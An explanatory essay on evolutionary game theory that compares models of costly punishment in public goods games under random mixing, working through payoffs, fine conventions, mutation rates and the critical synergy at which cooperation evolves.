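# Can costly punishment of free-riders be sustained in well-mixed populations of public goods players?

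## The public goods game, costly punishment and random mixing

A public goods game models a joint effort, such as a collective hunt or the defence of a village, whose results everyone shares whether or not they helped. Each player decides whether to contribute to a common pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and the whole group splits it equally. Economists and psychologists run the game in laboratories with real money, and biologists use it to study how cooperation could evolve among unrelated individuals. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004) describe a typical laboratory version in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*. Six strangers receive ten dollars each and may invest any part of it. The experimenter triples the pot and divides it equally among them. If all of them invest everything, each leaves with thirty dollars. But every dollar invested returns only fifty cents to its investor, so each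 player has a reason to hold back, and contributions dwindle over repeated rounds.

One remedy is to let players fine those who contributed nothing. This punishment is costly because the player who imposes the fine also pays. Contributors are therefore tempted to leave the fining to others and enjoy its effects for free, and theorists call those who do so second-order free-riders. They disagree about whether punishment can survive this in a well-mixed population, where groups form at random from all players. Hauert (2005), in the online tutorial *Reward & Punishment*, held that punishment alone cannot establish lasting cooperation there. Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, reported simulations in which cooperation did emerge under random mixing, and at lower returns when players could punish. The disagreement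 is partly substantive and partly due to different units for the fine and different meanings of "sustained".

### A group of five

In a group of five players (n = 5), each player can contribute 1 or nothing. The pot is multiplied by the synergy factor r = 3 and then shared equally among all five. If everyone contributes, the pot of 5 becomes 15 and each player receives 3, a net gain of 2. If one player defects, the pot of 4 becomes 12 and each player receives 2.4, so the four contributors gain 1.4 each and the defector gains 2.4. Compared with full contribution, defecting raises the defector's payoff by 0.4 and lowers everyone else's by 0.6.

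The same comparison holds whatever the other four do:

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The gap is 0.4 in every row because a contribution of 1 returns r/n = 3/5 to the player who makes it, and the rest goes to the other players. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) gives the net cost of a contribution of size c as c(1 − r/n), which is positive whenever r is below n. If everybody contributes, each player gains c(r − 1), which is positive whenever r is above 1. The dilemma therefore exists for r between 1 and n. Below 1, players lose even if everybody contributes, and above n, each player gains by contributing whatever the others do.

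The upper limit is slightly higher in a small population, because contributors cannot draw themselves as co-players and so, on average, meet slightly fewer contributors than defectors do. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected threshold as r > n(N − 1)/(N − n), where N is the population size. For groups of five drawn from 100 people, the threshold is about 5.2 instead of 5.

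### Adding punishment

In the extended game a second stage follows. The players see who contributed, and some of them fine those who did not. This is peer punishment, and the basic model has three kinds of player. Cooperators contribute and do not punish. Defectors do neither. Punishers contribute and then pay to fine every defector in their group. (Some models also include defectors who punish other defectors. They bear both the fines and the cost of fining, and do badly.)

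Let β be the fine that one punisher imposes on one defector, and γ the amount that imposing it costs the punisher. In a group with n_C cooperators, n_D defectors and n_P punishers, and contributions of 1, the payoffs are:

- cooperator: r(n_C + n_P)/n − 1
- defector: r(n_C + n_P)/n − βn_P
- punisher: r(n_C + n_P)/n − 1 − γn_D

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) uses the group above (n = 5, r = 3) with β = 1 and γ = 0.3. One defector among four punishers receives 2.4 from the pot, pays four fines and ends at −1.6, while each punisher ends at 1.1. A lone punisher among four defectors receives 0.6, but pays 1 into the pot and 1.2 for four acts of punishment. That player also ends at −1.6, the same payoff as the lone defector, while each of the four defectors ends at −0.4.

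If a cooperator replaces one of the four punishers in the first group, the cooperator earns 1.4 and the three remaining punishers still earn 1.1. The cooperator's advantage is always γn_D, the cost of punishing the defectors present, so it shrinks as defectors become rare. Much of the theoretical dispute concerns the case where no defectors remain and the advantage is zero.

### Two ways of stating the fine

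In the model of Hauert and colleagues, β is the fine each punisher imposes on each defector, so a defector who faces four punishers loses 4β. Hintze and Adami use β for the largest total fine a defector can receive. They count a group as one player plus k co-players, so that n = k + 1, and each punisher imposes a fine of β/k at a cost of γ/k. A defector whose four co-players all punish therefore loses 4 × β/4 = β.

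Multiplying a per-punisher figure by n − 1 gives the whole-group figure, and dividing by n − 1 reverses the conversion. The values in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, β = 1 and γ = 0.3, become 4 and 1.2 in the convention of Hintze and Adami. Their standard values, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, become 0.2 and 0.05 per punisher. The fine in *Via Freedom to Coercion* is therefore five times theirs, although the published values of 1 and 0.8 look similar. Hintze and Adami varied β and γ between 0 and 1 when they mapped the effect of punishment, so the fine and cost that Hauert and colleagues used, once converted, both lie outside that range.

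The size of the contribution also matters, since a fine of 2 is mild if the contribution is 4. Notation varies between papers. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses γ for the fine and λ for the cost. The table compares one set of values from each of four models, with contributions scaled to 1 and groups of five throughout.

| Model | r | Fine and cost as published | Fine and cost per punisher, scaled | Total fine if all four co-players punish |
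|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauert and colleagues | 3 | 1 and 0.3 | 1 and 0.3 | 4 |
| Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund | 1.5 | 2 and 1 (contribution 4) | 0.5 and 0.25 | 2 |
| Feng and colleagues | 2 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Hintze and Adami | 3 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.05 | 0.8 |

Moving from groups of five to groups of ten raises the largest possible total fine on a free-rider from 4β to 9β under the per-punisher convention, but leaves it at β under the whole-group convention. An apparent effect of group size can therefore be partly due to heavier fines.

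### What random mixing means

A population is well-mixed if every group is a fresh random draw from all its members, so a player's strategy does not affect whom that player meets. Hintze and Adami checked this in their simulations and found that cooperators and defectors were equally likely to encounter a cooperator.

Random mixing does not make all groups alike. If half of a very large population contributes, a player has one chance in sixteen of meeting four contributors and the same chance of meeting none. But the pot and the fines both add up player by player, so a player's expected payoff depends only on the average mix. Theorists can then do a mean-field analysis, a calculation in which everybody faces the population's average composition. Let x_C, x_D and x_P be the shares of cooperators, defectors and punishers. Each player has n − 1 co-players, of whom (n − 1)x_P punish on average,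 and all players expect the same income B = r(n − 1)(x_C + x_P)/n from other people's contributions. With per-punisher fines, the expected payoffs are:

- cooperator: B − (1 − r/n)
- defector: B − (n − 1)βx_P
- punisher: B − (1 − r/n) − (n − 1)γx_D

Cooperators thus do better than defectors once (n − 1)βx_P exceeds 1 − r/n. At an r of 3, this requires punishers to make up only 10 per cent of the population with the heavier fines of Hauert and colleagues, but 50 per cent with the lighter fines of Hintze and Adami. Punishers need a larger share to do better than defectors, because they must also recover the cost of punishing. If the population contains only punishers and defectors, a formula derived by Feng and colleagues gives a break-even share of [(n − 1)γ + 1 − r/n] / [(n − 1)(β + γ)], which is about 31 per cent for the heavier fines and 60 per cent for the lighter ones. Punishers drive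 defectors out above this share and are driven out below it.

When some players may stay out of the game, the number of participants varies from group to group. Payoffs then depend on the full distribution of groups and no longer follow as simply from the average mix of players.

The basic model has no neighbours, no lasting groups and no reputations. A punisher who fines a defector is no more likely than anyone else to meet that defector again, so the punisher gets no special benefit if the defector reforms. Players also can't find out beforehand who punishes and adjust their behaviour. According to Hauert, punishment needs additions such as local interaction and reputation to support lasting cooperation.

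### How strategies spread

Payoffs alone do not determine what happens to a population. A model also needs a rule by which successful strategies become more common. For very large populations the usual rule is the replicator equation:

rate of change of x_i = x_i(π_i − ⟨π⟩)

Here x_i is the share of players who use strategy i, π_i is their payoff and ⟨π⟩ is the average payoff in the population. A strategy's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. The equation describes players who have offspring in proportion to their payoffs. It also describes players who occasionally compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen player and, if that player earns more, copy that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

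Suppose 60 per cent of the population are cooperators, 20 per cent defectors and 20 per cent punishers, with n = 5 and r = 3. Under the fines of Hauert and colleagues, the expected payoffs are 1.52 for cooperators, 1.12 for defectors and 1.28 for punishers, with an average of about 1.39. Defectors and punishers both decline, though punishers decline more slowly. Under the fines of Hintze and Adami, the payoffs are 1.52, 1.76 and 1.48, and defectors take over. The outcomes differ because each punisher takes 1 from a defector in Hauert and colleagues' model but only 0.2 in Hintze and Adami's, a difference that is hard to see from the published values of β, 1 and 0.8.

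The choice of rule can matter too. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund compared the replicator equation with a rule under which players always copy anyone who earns more, however small the difference. Their population could linger near a state full of punishers under the replicator equation, but every mixed starting point led straight to defection under the second rule.

The replicator equation has no room for luck, and a strategy that dies out never returns. Finite populations have both luck and, in most models, a way back. In the Moran process, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008) describe in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, one individual at a time reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. Fitness is usually 1 − w + wπ, where w is the strength of selection, that is, how much the game matters compared with everything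 else in life. A common alternative is pairwise imitation. Player X looks at a random player Y and copies Y's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−δ(P_Y − P_X)])

where P_X and P_Y are their payoffs and δ again measures the strength of selection. Take the punisher with 1.28 and the cooperator with 1.52 from the example above. If δ is 1, the punisher switches with a probability of 56 per cent. If δ is 0.01, a value Wang and colleagues use, the probability is 50.06 per cent, barely different from tossing a coin. Players sometimes copy people who do worse than they do.

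Mutation can reintroduce strategies that have died out. With probability μ, the mutation rate, a player adopts a random strategy instead of copying someone, which can represent either a genetic change or a person experimenting. Hauert and colleagues ran simulations with μ = 0.001, whereas Hintze and Adami used 2 per cent for each of two genes, one for the probability of contributing and one for the probability of punishing. If mutations are rare enough, each new type either dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so the population almost always consists of a single type. We can then calculate the fraction of time that each type makes up the whole population.

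When two strategies have equal payoffs, their shares of the population change only by chance, a process called neutral drift. A single newcomer then takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. Cooperators and punishers have equal payoffs when there are no defectors, so in a population of one cooperator and 99 punishers, the cooperator's strategy has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually replacing punishment. Long simulations include many such newcomers.

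### Three meanings of "sustained"

Punishment is stable once common if a few newcomers in a population of punishers die out. Defectors die out if (n − 1)β > 1 − r/n, meaning that the total fine from a group of punishers exceeds the net cost of contributing. At r = 3 that cost is 0.4, and the total fine is 4 with the values of Hauert and colleagues and 0.8 with those of Hintze and Adami, so both sets of values meet the condition. Cooperators, however, earn the same payoff as punishers in such a population and can replace them by drift. A claim that punishment is "stable" may therefore be true only against defectors. García and Traulsen (2025) add in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that stability concerns states a population has already reached and does not explain how it could get there.

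**Able to spread from rarity.** In a very large population of defectors, everyone earns 0. A rare punisher earns −(1 − r/n) − (n − 1)γ, which is −1.6 with the heavier punishment and −0.6 with the lighter. The fine β does not affect this payoff, and however severe it is, it hurts only the few defectors who happen to meet the punisher. Raising the fine can therefore make punishment as stable as one likes without helping it get started. In a finite population, a single punisher may still take over by luck, and selection helps punishers spread if this happens with probability greater than 1/N. García and Traulsen regard getting cooperation to emerge from nothing as usually harder than stabilising it.

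Punishers can be common for reasons unrelated to their payoffs, such as drift or mutation that keeps replacing those who disappear. Wang and colleagues therefore count a strategy as favoured by selection only if it is more common in the long run than it would be under neutral drift. With cooperators, defectors and punishers, that means more than a third of the population. Two of these three strategies contribute, so the benchmark for contributors is two-thirds. In the simulations of Hintze and Adami, a mutation replaces a player's probability of punishing with a random number between 0 and 1. If punishing makes no difference to anyone's success, the average probability settles at one half, so a population that punishes half the time is not evidence that selection favours punishment.

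## The argument that punishment decays under random mixing

Fining free-riders helps everyone in the group, including those who never pay for it, so punishment is itself a public good. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi made this point in the title of a 1986 paper, *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*. The sceptical case begins with the problem this creates, which is that if people contribute to the pot only when somebody fines them, it is unclear why they would pay to fine others.

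In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) studied how punishment evolves. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise one of their results as showing that punishment may spread at first if punishers gain more from punishing than they lose by it, but cannot exceed a modest frequency because contributors who do not punish can exploit those who do. Under random mixing, punishment cannot spread even that far, because punishers get no special benefit when the players they punish start contributing.

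The "anything else" in the title refers to a more hopeful result, which later theorists often cite. A norm that requires punishing everyone who deviates from it can persist once it is common, whatever else it prescribes. In the basic public goods game, however, punishers fine only defectors. The argument that punishment decays depends on this, because cooperators who do not punish also deviate from the norm but are not fined.

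The table illustrates the argument with expected payoffs in a very large population. The example uses n = 5, r = 3, a fine of β = 1 per punisher and a punishment cost of γ = 0.3.

| Population | Cooperator | Defector | Punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all defectors | −0.4 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Almost all punishers | 2.0 | −1.6 | 2.0 |
| Half cooperators, half punishers, hardly any defectors | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
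| 90% cooperators, 10% punishers, hardly any defectors | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% cooperators, 5% punishers, hardly any defectors | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 47.5% cooperators, 2.5% punishers, 50% defectors | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

### A lone punisher among defectors

In the example, a lone punisher ends at −1.6, while the four defectors in the same group end at −0.4 each. The punisher does even worse compared with the rest of the population. Among 100 players, a given defector is in the punisher's group only 4 times in 99, so the average defector loses less than 0.02 per game.

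In a finite population, a punisher could still take over by chance. Hauert and colleagues used the Moran process with a selection strength of 0.249. Under that rule, a single punisher has about a one in a million chance of taking over a population of 99 defectors, compared with one in a hundred under neutral drift. The chance is so low because punishers earn less than defectors until they make up about 31 per cent of the population, so they have to spread through some thirty replacements by luck, against selection.

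### Drift among contributors

If punishers become common and defectors disappear, cooperators earn as much as punishers and can replace them by neutral drift (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009, *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*). Among 100 players, a successful replacement takes 99 generations on average.

Cooperators that go on to take over a population of punishers appear at the same rate whatever the population's size, because a larger population produces more new cooperators but gives each a smaller chance of taking over. If players switch to a random other strategy at a rate of μ = 0.001, half of the switches by punishers produce cooperators. A population of M players then produces Mμ/2 new cooperators per generation, each with a 1/M chance of taking over, so a successful one appears about once every 2/μ = 2,000 generations. It takes longer to spread in a larger population.

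Punishers can decline even without drift. In the replicator equation, which leaves out chance, any mixture of cooperators and punishers stays fixed as long as there are no defectors. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* traces what happens when mutation or migration repeatedly introduces a few defectors. If there are enough punishers, the defectors die out, but until they do, punishing them lowers the punishers' payoffs and not the cooperators'. The ratio of punishers to cooperators is slightly lower after each arrival, so repeated arrivals push the population towards the region where defectors can take over.

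The size of these losses follows from the payoffs. Let p be the share of punishers among the contributors and ε the small share of defectors that arrives. The ratio of punishers to cooperators then falls by a proportion of roughly

(n − 1)γε / [(n − 1)βp − (1 − r/n)]

The numerator is the cost of punishing and the denominator is the speed at which defectors disappear. With the example's values, an influx of 1 per cent defectors into an even mixture reduces punishers from 50 to about 49.8 per cent of contributors. If punishers start at 20 per cent, the same influx lowers their share by about half a percentage point, because fewer punishers take longer to drive the defectors out. About 120 such influxes reduce punishers from half of the contributors to a tenth. Punishers therefore lose a little of their share each time they drive out defectors, and nothing in this game restores it.

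### How many punishers are enough

Defectors return when too few contributors punish. If a share p of the contributors are punishers, a rare defector's expected fines, (n − 1)βp, equal the saving from not contributing, 1 − r/n, when p is

p* = (1 − r/n) / [β(n − 1)]

Defection brings no net gain above this share. The threshold is 0.4/4, or 10 per cent, in the example and 0.4/0.8, or 50 per cent, with Hintze and Adami's lighter fines.

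When exactly 10 per cent of players are punishers, punishment deters defection only on average. A defector has a 66 per cent chance (0.9 to the fourth power) of meeting no punisher and earning 2.4, but occasional heavy losses in other groups cancel the gain.

Heavier fines reduce p*, which helps against defectors, but even very severe fines do little against drift. In a population of 100 punishers, the descendants of one cooperator reach 50 players with a probability of 1 in 50, 90 players with a probability of 1 in 90 and 99 players with a probability of 1 in 99. Going from the light fines to those of the example therefore almost halves the chance that a given cooperator's descendants become numerous enough for defectors to invade. Then multiplying the fine by ten, so that punishers need to make up only 1 per cent of the population, reduces that chance by only another tenth.

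Below p*, the decline is self-reinforcing. Once defectors make up half of the population, the few remaining punishers earn 0.2, while cooperators earn 0.8 and defectors earn 1.1 (last row of the table). The punishers disappear first, followed by the cooperators.

### One hundred players in a compulsory game

Hauert and colleagues combined these steps in a finite population of 100 players, who had to play the game in groups of five with the payoffs of the example. When mutations are very rare, the population changes through a series of takeovers, and they calculated the probability of each. A single cooperator takes over a population of punishers with a probability of 0.01. A single defector takes over a population of cooperators with a probability of 0.08, and needs only about 50 generations to do so. A punisher can also replace the cooperators by drift before a defector does, but because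 its probability of taking over is only 0.01, this happens about one time in nine.

The way back is the lone punisher's one-in-a-million chance, and a lone cooperator among defectors fares about as badly. At a mutation rate of 0.001, a punisher who succeeds in taking over from defectors turns up roughly once in twenty million generations, against the 2,000 or so that a population of punishers lasts. Hauert and colleagues accordingly found the population in the defector state 100 per cent of the time, after rounding. They also ran simulations that began with punishers only, at a mutation rate of 0.001, and defectors still took over in the long run. (When they let players abstain from the game, punishers predominated instead.)

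Much of this argument still holds, and defection still prevails, under a stricter imitation rule. Traulsen and colleagues replaced the Moran process with a rule in which a player compares payoffs with another player chosen at random, always copies that player if they earn more, never if they earn less, and tosses a coin if they earn the same. When mutations are rare, only the ranking of payoffs matters under this rule, so the result does not depend on the exact fine, the cost of punishing or the synergy factor, as long as defectors beat cooperators, and punishers and defectors can each keep the other out when common.

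Other models show the same sequence, but with a long interlude. *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* describes simulations of finite, well-mixed populations in which cooperators and punishers coexisted by drift, with defectors suppressed, before defectors took over completely. Adding players who punish only under certain conditions lengthened the interlude when the threshold for punishing was low and nearly abolished it when the threshold was high, but defectors took over in both cases. According to the summary on Hauert's VirtualLabs website, Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak had already found in *Reward and Punishment* (2001) that punishment fails to bring about cooperation in simplified public goods games unless players have reputations.

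The argument establishes the proportion of time a population spends in each state over very long periods. A population of punishers that lasts 2,000 generations would look stable to an observer, and even if a generation means one round of imitation rather than a human lifetime, it might still last longer than most institutions. Sceptics argue that nothing pulls such a population back when it starts to drift, and that its collapse is effectively permanent.

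### When players experiment often

This argument assumes that new strategies arise rarely. For the calculation with single-type populations, Traulsen and colleagues require μM² to be much smaller than 1, where μ is the mutation rate and M is the population size. For 100 players, that means a mutation rate far below one in 10,000. Hauert and colleagues found in simulations that the approximation still works at rates of around 1/M, or 1 per cent here.

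Such low mutation rates suit genes, but people also try things out, act on emotion and attempt to outguess each other. Traulsen and colleagues note that about 20 per cent of players cooperate in compulsory public goods experiments without punishment, although defection always earns more, and conclude that mutation rates above 10 per cent are reasonable for human behaviour. This inference is rough, since people may contribute for reasons other than trying out strategies, but it makes frequent mutation worth taking seriously.

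At high mutation rates, defectors never disappear, so punishers always have someone to fine. Fining lowers their payoffs, so they earn less than cooperators, who fine no one. The two types therefore no longer have the equal payoffs that make drift between them possible. But frequent mutation also keeps producing new punishers, whatever they earn.

Traulsen and colleagues simulated the game with the payoffs of the example and their strict copying rule, averaging over a billion imitation steps for each mutation rate. At low rates defectors dominated. At a rate of about 0.2 the population had two stable states, one close to full defection and one close to full cooperation, and could move between them by chance. At 0.5 only one stable state remained. Cooperators were the most common type in it because of the punishers, even though punishers were barely more common than defectors.

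The deterrence threshold helps to explain the pattern. If a fraction μ of the population is always adopting one of three strategies at random, each strategy has an average share of at least μ/3. At a mutation rate of 0.2, this guarantees punishers 6.7 per cent, less than the 10 per cent needed to make defection unprofitable, so a population of defectors can persist. At 0.5, it guarantees them 16.7 per cent, and defectors do worse than cooperators in any mixture the population can settle into. Defectors are guaranteed the same share, so punishers earn at least 0.2 less per game than cooperators, who win because they benefit from the deterrence without punishing.

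Hauert and colleagues had earlier taken a more favourable view of how frequent mutation affects punishers. They wrote that a steady supply of defectors keeps punishers active and prevents cooperators from undermining them, so punishers can prevail in the compulsory game. If this means that defectors give punishers an advantage over cooperators, it is hard to reconcile with the payoffs, because a punisher never earns more than a cooperator in the same population and earns less whenever a defector is present.

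The strength of selection helps reconcile the two accounts. Under the strict copying rule, a punisher who earns slightly less than a cooperator always switches when the two compare payoffs. Under the Moran process with a selection strength of 0.249, the same small difference has little effect, and mutation can offset the loss of punishers. The long-run shares below come from a mean-field calculation for the Moran process with a mutation rate of 10 per cent, using the fines from the example and, for comparison, the lighter fines of Hintze and Adami (0.2 and 0.05 per punisher).

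| Fine and cost per punisher | Cooperators | Punishers | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | 52% | 35.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.2 and 0.05 | 28% | 24% | 48% |

With the heavier fines, contributors make up 87.5 per cent of the population, well above the two-thirds that mutation alone would produce. Punishers slightly exceed the one-third expected from mutation alone because they clearly outperform defectors, though they still trail cooperators. So selection can favour punishers a little when players experiment often and copy success only loosely. If players copy success strictly, the cost of punishing matters more, and frequent mutation supports cooperation without making punishers common.

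The lighter fines give a different result, and more mutation would not change it. At r = 3, punishers would have to make up more than half of the population to deter defectors. Mutation supplies cooperators and punishers equally and cooperators earn more, so punishers cannot outnumber cooperators in the long run and cannot reach that share. Frequent mutation can therefore rescue cooperation in the three-strategy game only if the fines are heavy enough for a minority of punishers to deter defectors. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (2010) reports that the mutation rate also influences the return at which cooperation appears in simulations where each player's probability of punishing evolves.

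Even with heavy fines, whether mutation can rescue punishment depends on how likely each strategy is to turn into each of the others. Most models assume that all these changes are equally likely. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried other plausible patterns and found less cooperation than in earlier results, both in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a public goods game with punishment. This could happen if, for example, people start punishing only after they have got used to contributing, because a population of defectors would then produce few punishers however much its members experimented.

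In *Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015), a cooperative equilibrium existed at lower mutation rates when all cooperators automatically paid a fixed tax to compensate punishers. When the tax was optional, cooperators who paid it had to compete with those who free-rode on it, and defection increased.

### Lasting mixtures of cooperators and punishers

The decay argument would fail if a mixture of cooperators and punishers could restore itself after a disturbance. For that to happen, punishers would have to earn more than cooperators when punishers were scarce and less when they were plentiful. In the basic game, punishers never earn more than cooperators, so any model with such a mixture must add a reward for punishing or a penalty for not punishing.

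Oya and Ohtsuki's *Stable polymorphism of cooperators and punishers in a public goods game* (2017) presents a stable mixture in which both types persist side by side. The paper's subject terms include social norms and population structure, neither of which is in the basic game. Sasaki and Uchida's *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) lists it among the few models that combine punishment with reciprocity, meaning help that depends on how people have behaved. Oya and Ohtsuki's result is therefore compatible with the decay argument, which concerns anonymous players whose treatment of others doesn't affect how others treat them.

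Reciprocity does not automatically protect punishers either. Sasaki and Uchida studied a game in which randomly paired players decide whether to help each other and everyone can see who has a good or bad reputation. One type of player helps people in good standing and fines the rest. This type can coexist with unconditional helpers in a range of proportions, but only because the two types earn the same. Once conditional players had to pay a small fee for the effort of watching and remembering, the two types could no longer coexist and the unconditional helpers won.

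The same fee would speed up decay in the public goods game. Suppose that being ready to punish costs 0.05 per game even when there is nobody to fine. With 100 players and the selection strength used by Hauert and colleagues, a lone cooperator's chance of replacing the punishers rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 63, while a lone punisher's chance of replacing the cooperators falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 170. The assumption that the two types tie exactly therefore favours punishers, and dropping it strengthens the sceptical argument.

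Sasaki and Uchida found a version of punishment that survives a modest fee. Its players also pass on help they have received, and they coexist with defectors instead of eliminating them. An unconditional helper who helps a defector loses a good reputation and becomes a target for fines, so unconditional helpers cannot invade while defectors are present. The mixture recovers from small disturbances in a well-mixed population and without frequent mutation. However, it requires public, error-free reputations and a game between pairs instead of a common pot. Players who follow the strategy also still die out among the defectors if they start below a threshold number, much as the lone punisher does.

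## The argument that high returns let punishment support cooperation

Most of the calculations in which punishment decays use a synergy factor of 3 in groups of five, so contributors lose 40 per cent of what they put in. Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami found that when contributors recover more of what they put in, punishment can help cooperation to evolve even if players meet at random. Earlier theorists had thought that punishment could do this only with fixed neighbours, reputations or the freedom to stay out of the game. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* set out the argument in 2010. Hintze and Adami posted a longer paper, *Punishment catalyzes the evolution of cooperation*, in 2012, and revised and retitled it in 2015.

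At a synergy factor of 3, their simulations also ended in defection, consistent with what Hauert and colleagues found for the compulsory game at that return. The dispute is about higher returns and whether selection maintains the punishment that appears there.

### The critical synergy

Hintze and Adami state the fine β and the cost γ for a whole group of k co-players, so if a share ρ of them punish, a defector expects to lose βρ. A contributor loses the net cost of contributing, 1 − r/(k + 1). Other people's contributions bring both the same income, so contributing pays better than defecting if

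r/(k + 1) − 1 + βρ > 0, or r > (k + 1)(1 − βρ)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the critical synergy. It is the deterrence threshold from the sceptical argument, solved for the return instead of the share of punishers. With the standard values k = 4 and β = 0.8, it equals 5 − 4ρ.

The cost γ does not appear because the formula compares a contributor and a defector who are equally likely to punish, so the cost is the same for both and cancels. Hintze and Adami tested the formula under these conditions by giving every player, defectors included, the same fixed probability of punishing and letting only the probability of contributing evolve. They ran 100 simulations at each return, in steps of 0.5, and estimated the return at which the average probability of contributing crossed one half. The estimates matched the formula within their margin of error. Adami, Schossau and Hintze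 (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, report the same agreement for groups of nine.

| Fixed probability of punishing | Critical synergy, groups of five | Critical synergy, groups of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

In the groups of nine, the switch from defection to cooperation was gradual without punishment and abrupt when players punished often. These runs confirm that fines deter defection under random mixing, but they cannot show whether punishment lasts, because the players could not stop punishing.

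The 2015 version contains two errors that could mislead anyone who checks these figures. Its formula for a defector's payoff multiplies the fine by the number of defectors in the group, where the 2010 paper uses the number of punishers. Under the 2015 formula, a defector among four punishers would not be fined, and the critical synergy would not depend on how often people punish. In the simulations it did depend on this, in the predicted way, so the error must be in the printed formula, not the program. The second error is in the critical line for groups of nine, which the paper gives as 10 − 8p, where p is the probability of punishing. Its own formula gives 9 − 7.2p. The printed line cannot be right, because it puts the critical synergy at 10 when nobody punishes, but in a group of nine, contributors get back more than they put in at any synergy above 9.

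### When punishing contributors can spread

The cost of punishment matters again if defectors do not punish. Hintze and Adami therefore also worked out when a group of contributors who punish with probability π can grow among defectors who never do. Let x be the share of contributors in the population. A defector then expects fines of βπx, and a contributor expects to spend γπ(1 − x) on punishing. Contributors do better than defectors if

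r > (k + 1)[1 − βπx + γπ(1 − x)]

With k = 4, β = 0.8, γ = 0.2 and π = 1, the condition becomes r > 6 − 5x. Contributors who always punish then spread among defectors only if they already make up more than 60 per cent of the population at a return of 3, or more than 40 per cent at a return of 4.

Setting x to 1 and then to 0 gives the range in which history decides the outcome. Defectors cannot invade a population of such contributors if r is above 1, and the contributors cannot invade a population of defectors if r is below 6. Both populations are therefore stable against the other type at any return between 1 and 6. The range narrows if contributors punish less often:

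| Probability that a contributor punishes (π) | Returns at which both outcomes are stable | Break-even share of contributors at r = 3 | Break-even share of contributors at r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 6 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 2 to 5.75 | 73% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 3 to 5.5 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 4 to 5.25 | none | 100% |
| 0 | no such range | none | none |

More frequent punishment makes established cooperation safer, but it makes cooperation harder to start. Without punishment, a lone contributor can invade at a return above 5, while one who always punishes needs a return above 6, however heavy the fine. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) similarly finds that defectors prevail in well-mixed populations if they are common enough at the outset, whatever the fine. It also finds that punishment begins to work at a lower fine in well-mixed populations than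 in structured ones, which supports Hintze and Adami's view that random mixing does not make fines useless.

The table also suggests why cooperation might fail to last at a return of 3. If contributors always punished, cooperation could withstand a large influx of defectors. But once defectors are gone, the average probability of punishing drifts towards one half. At that value the break-even share of contributors is 100 per cent, so even one defector would take a fully cooperative population below it.

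### Simulations in which punishment evolves

The main simulations followed 1,024 players. Their probabilities of contributing and punishing both started at 0.5 and evolved with a mutation rate of 2 per cent per gene. In each round, or update, every player played with four randomly assigned co-players. Offspring of the more successful players then replaced 2 per cent of the population, so a generation took 50 updates on average.

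Each run lasted 500,000 updates, or about 10,000 generations. Hintze and Adami then picked a random player from the final population and traced its ancestors back to the start. The strategies on this line of descent won out in the long run, so their average shows what the conditions favoured. Hintze and Adami discarded the first 250,000 updates, in which the starting strategy might still matter, and the last 50,000, which might depend on the player picked. Players kept their accumulated payoffs between updates, but neither resetting these to zero nor changing the replacement rate altered the results.

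With the standard fine of 0.8 and cost of 0.2, the lines of descent at a return of 3 ended with almost no contribution or punishment. At a return of 4, players contributed about 70 per cent of the time and punished about 20 per cent of the time. At a return of 5, these rates were about 95 per cent and 40 per cent.

Hintze and Adami also varied the fine and the cost of punishing between 0 and 1. At a return of 3, cooperation evolved only when punishing cost nothing and the fine was close to its maximum. At 3.5, it evolved when the cost was very low and the fine heavy, and at 4 these conditions produced contribution rates of about 80 per cent. At 4.5, contributors prevailed at every cost of punishment if the fine was above 0.75. The 2010 simulations found cooperation under almost all settings at a return of 5, but this is weak evidence about the effect of punishment, since contributing breaks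 even at that return without fines.

The clearest evidence that punishment helps comes from a control in which nobody could punish. In that control, cooperation did not set in until a return of about 4.5 and became dominant only at 5. When punishment could evolve, the transition came at about 4.15, and players contributed more once cooperation was established. A transition at 4.15 corresponds, by the formula for the critical synergy, to about 21 per cent of players punishing, which is close to the 20 per cent observed at a return of 4. So even occasional punishment lowered the return that cooperation required by about a sixth.

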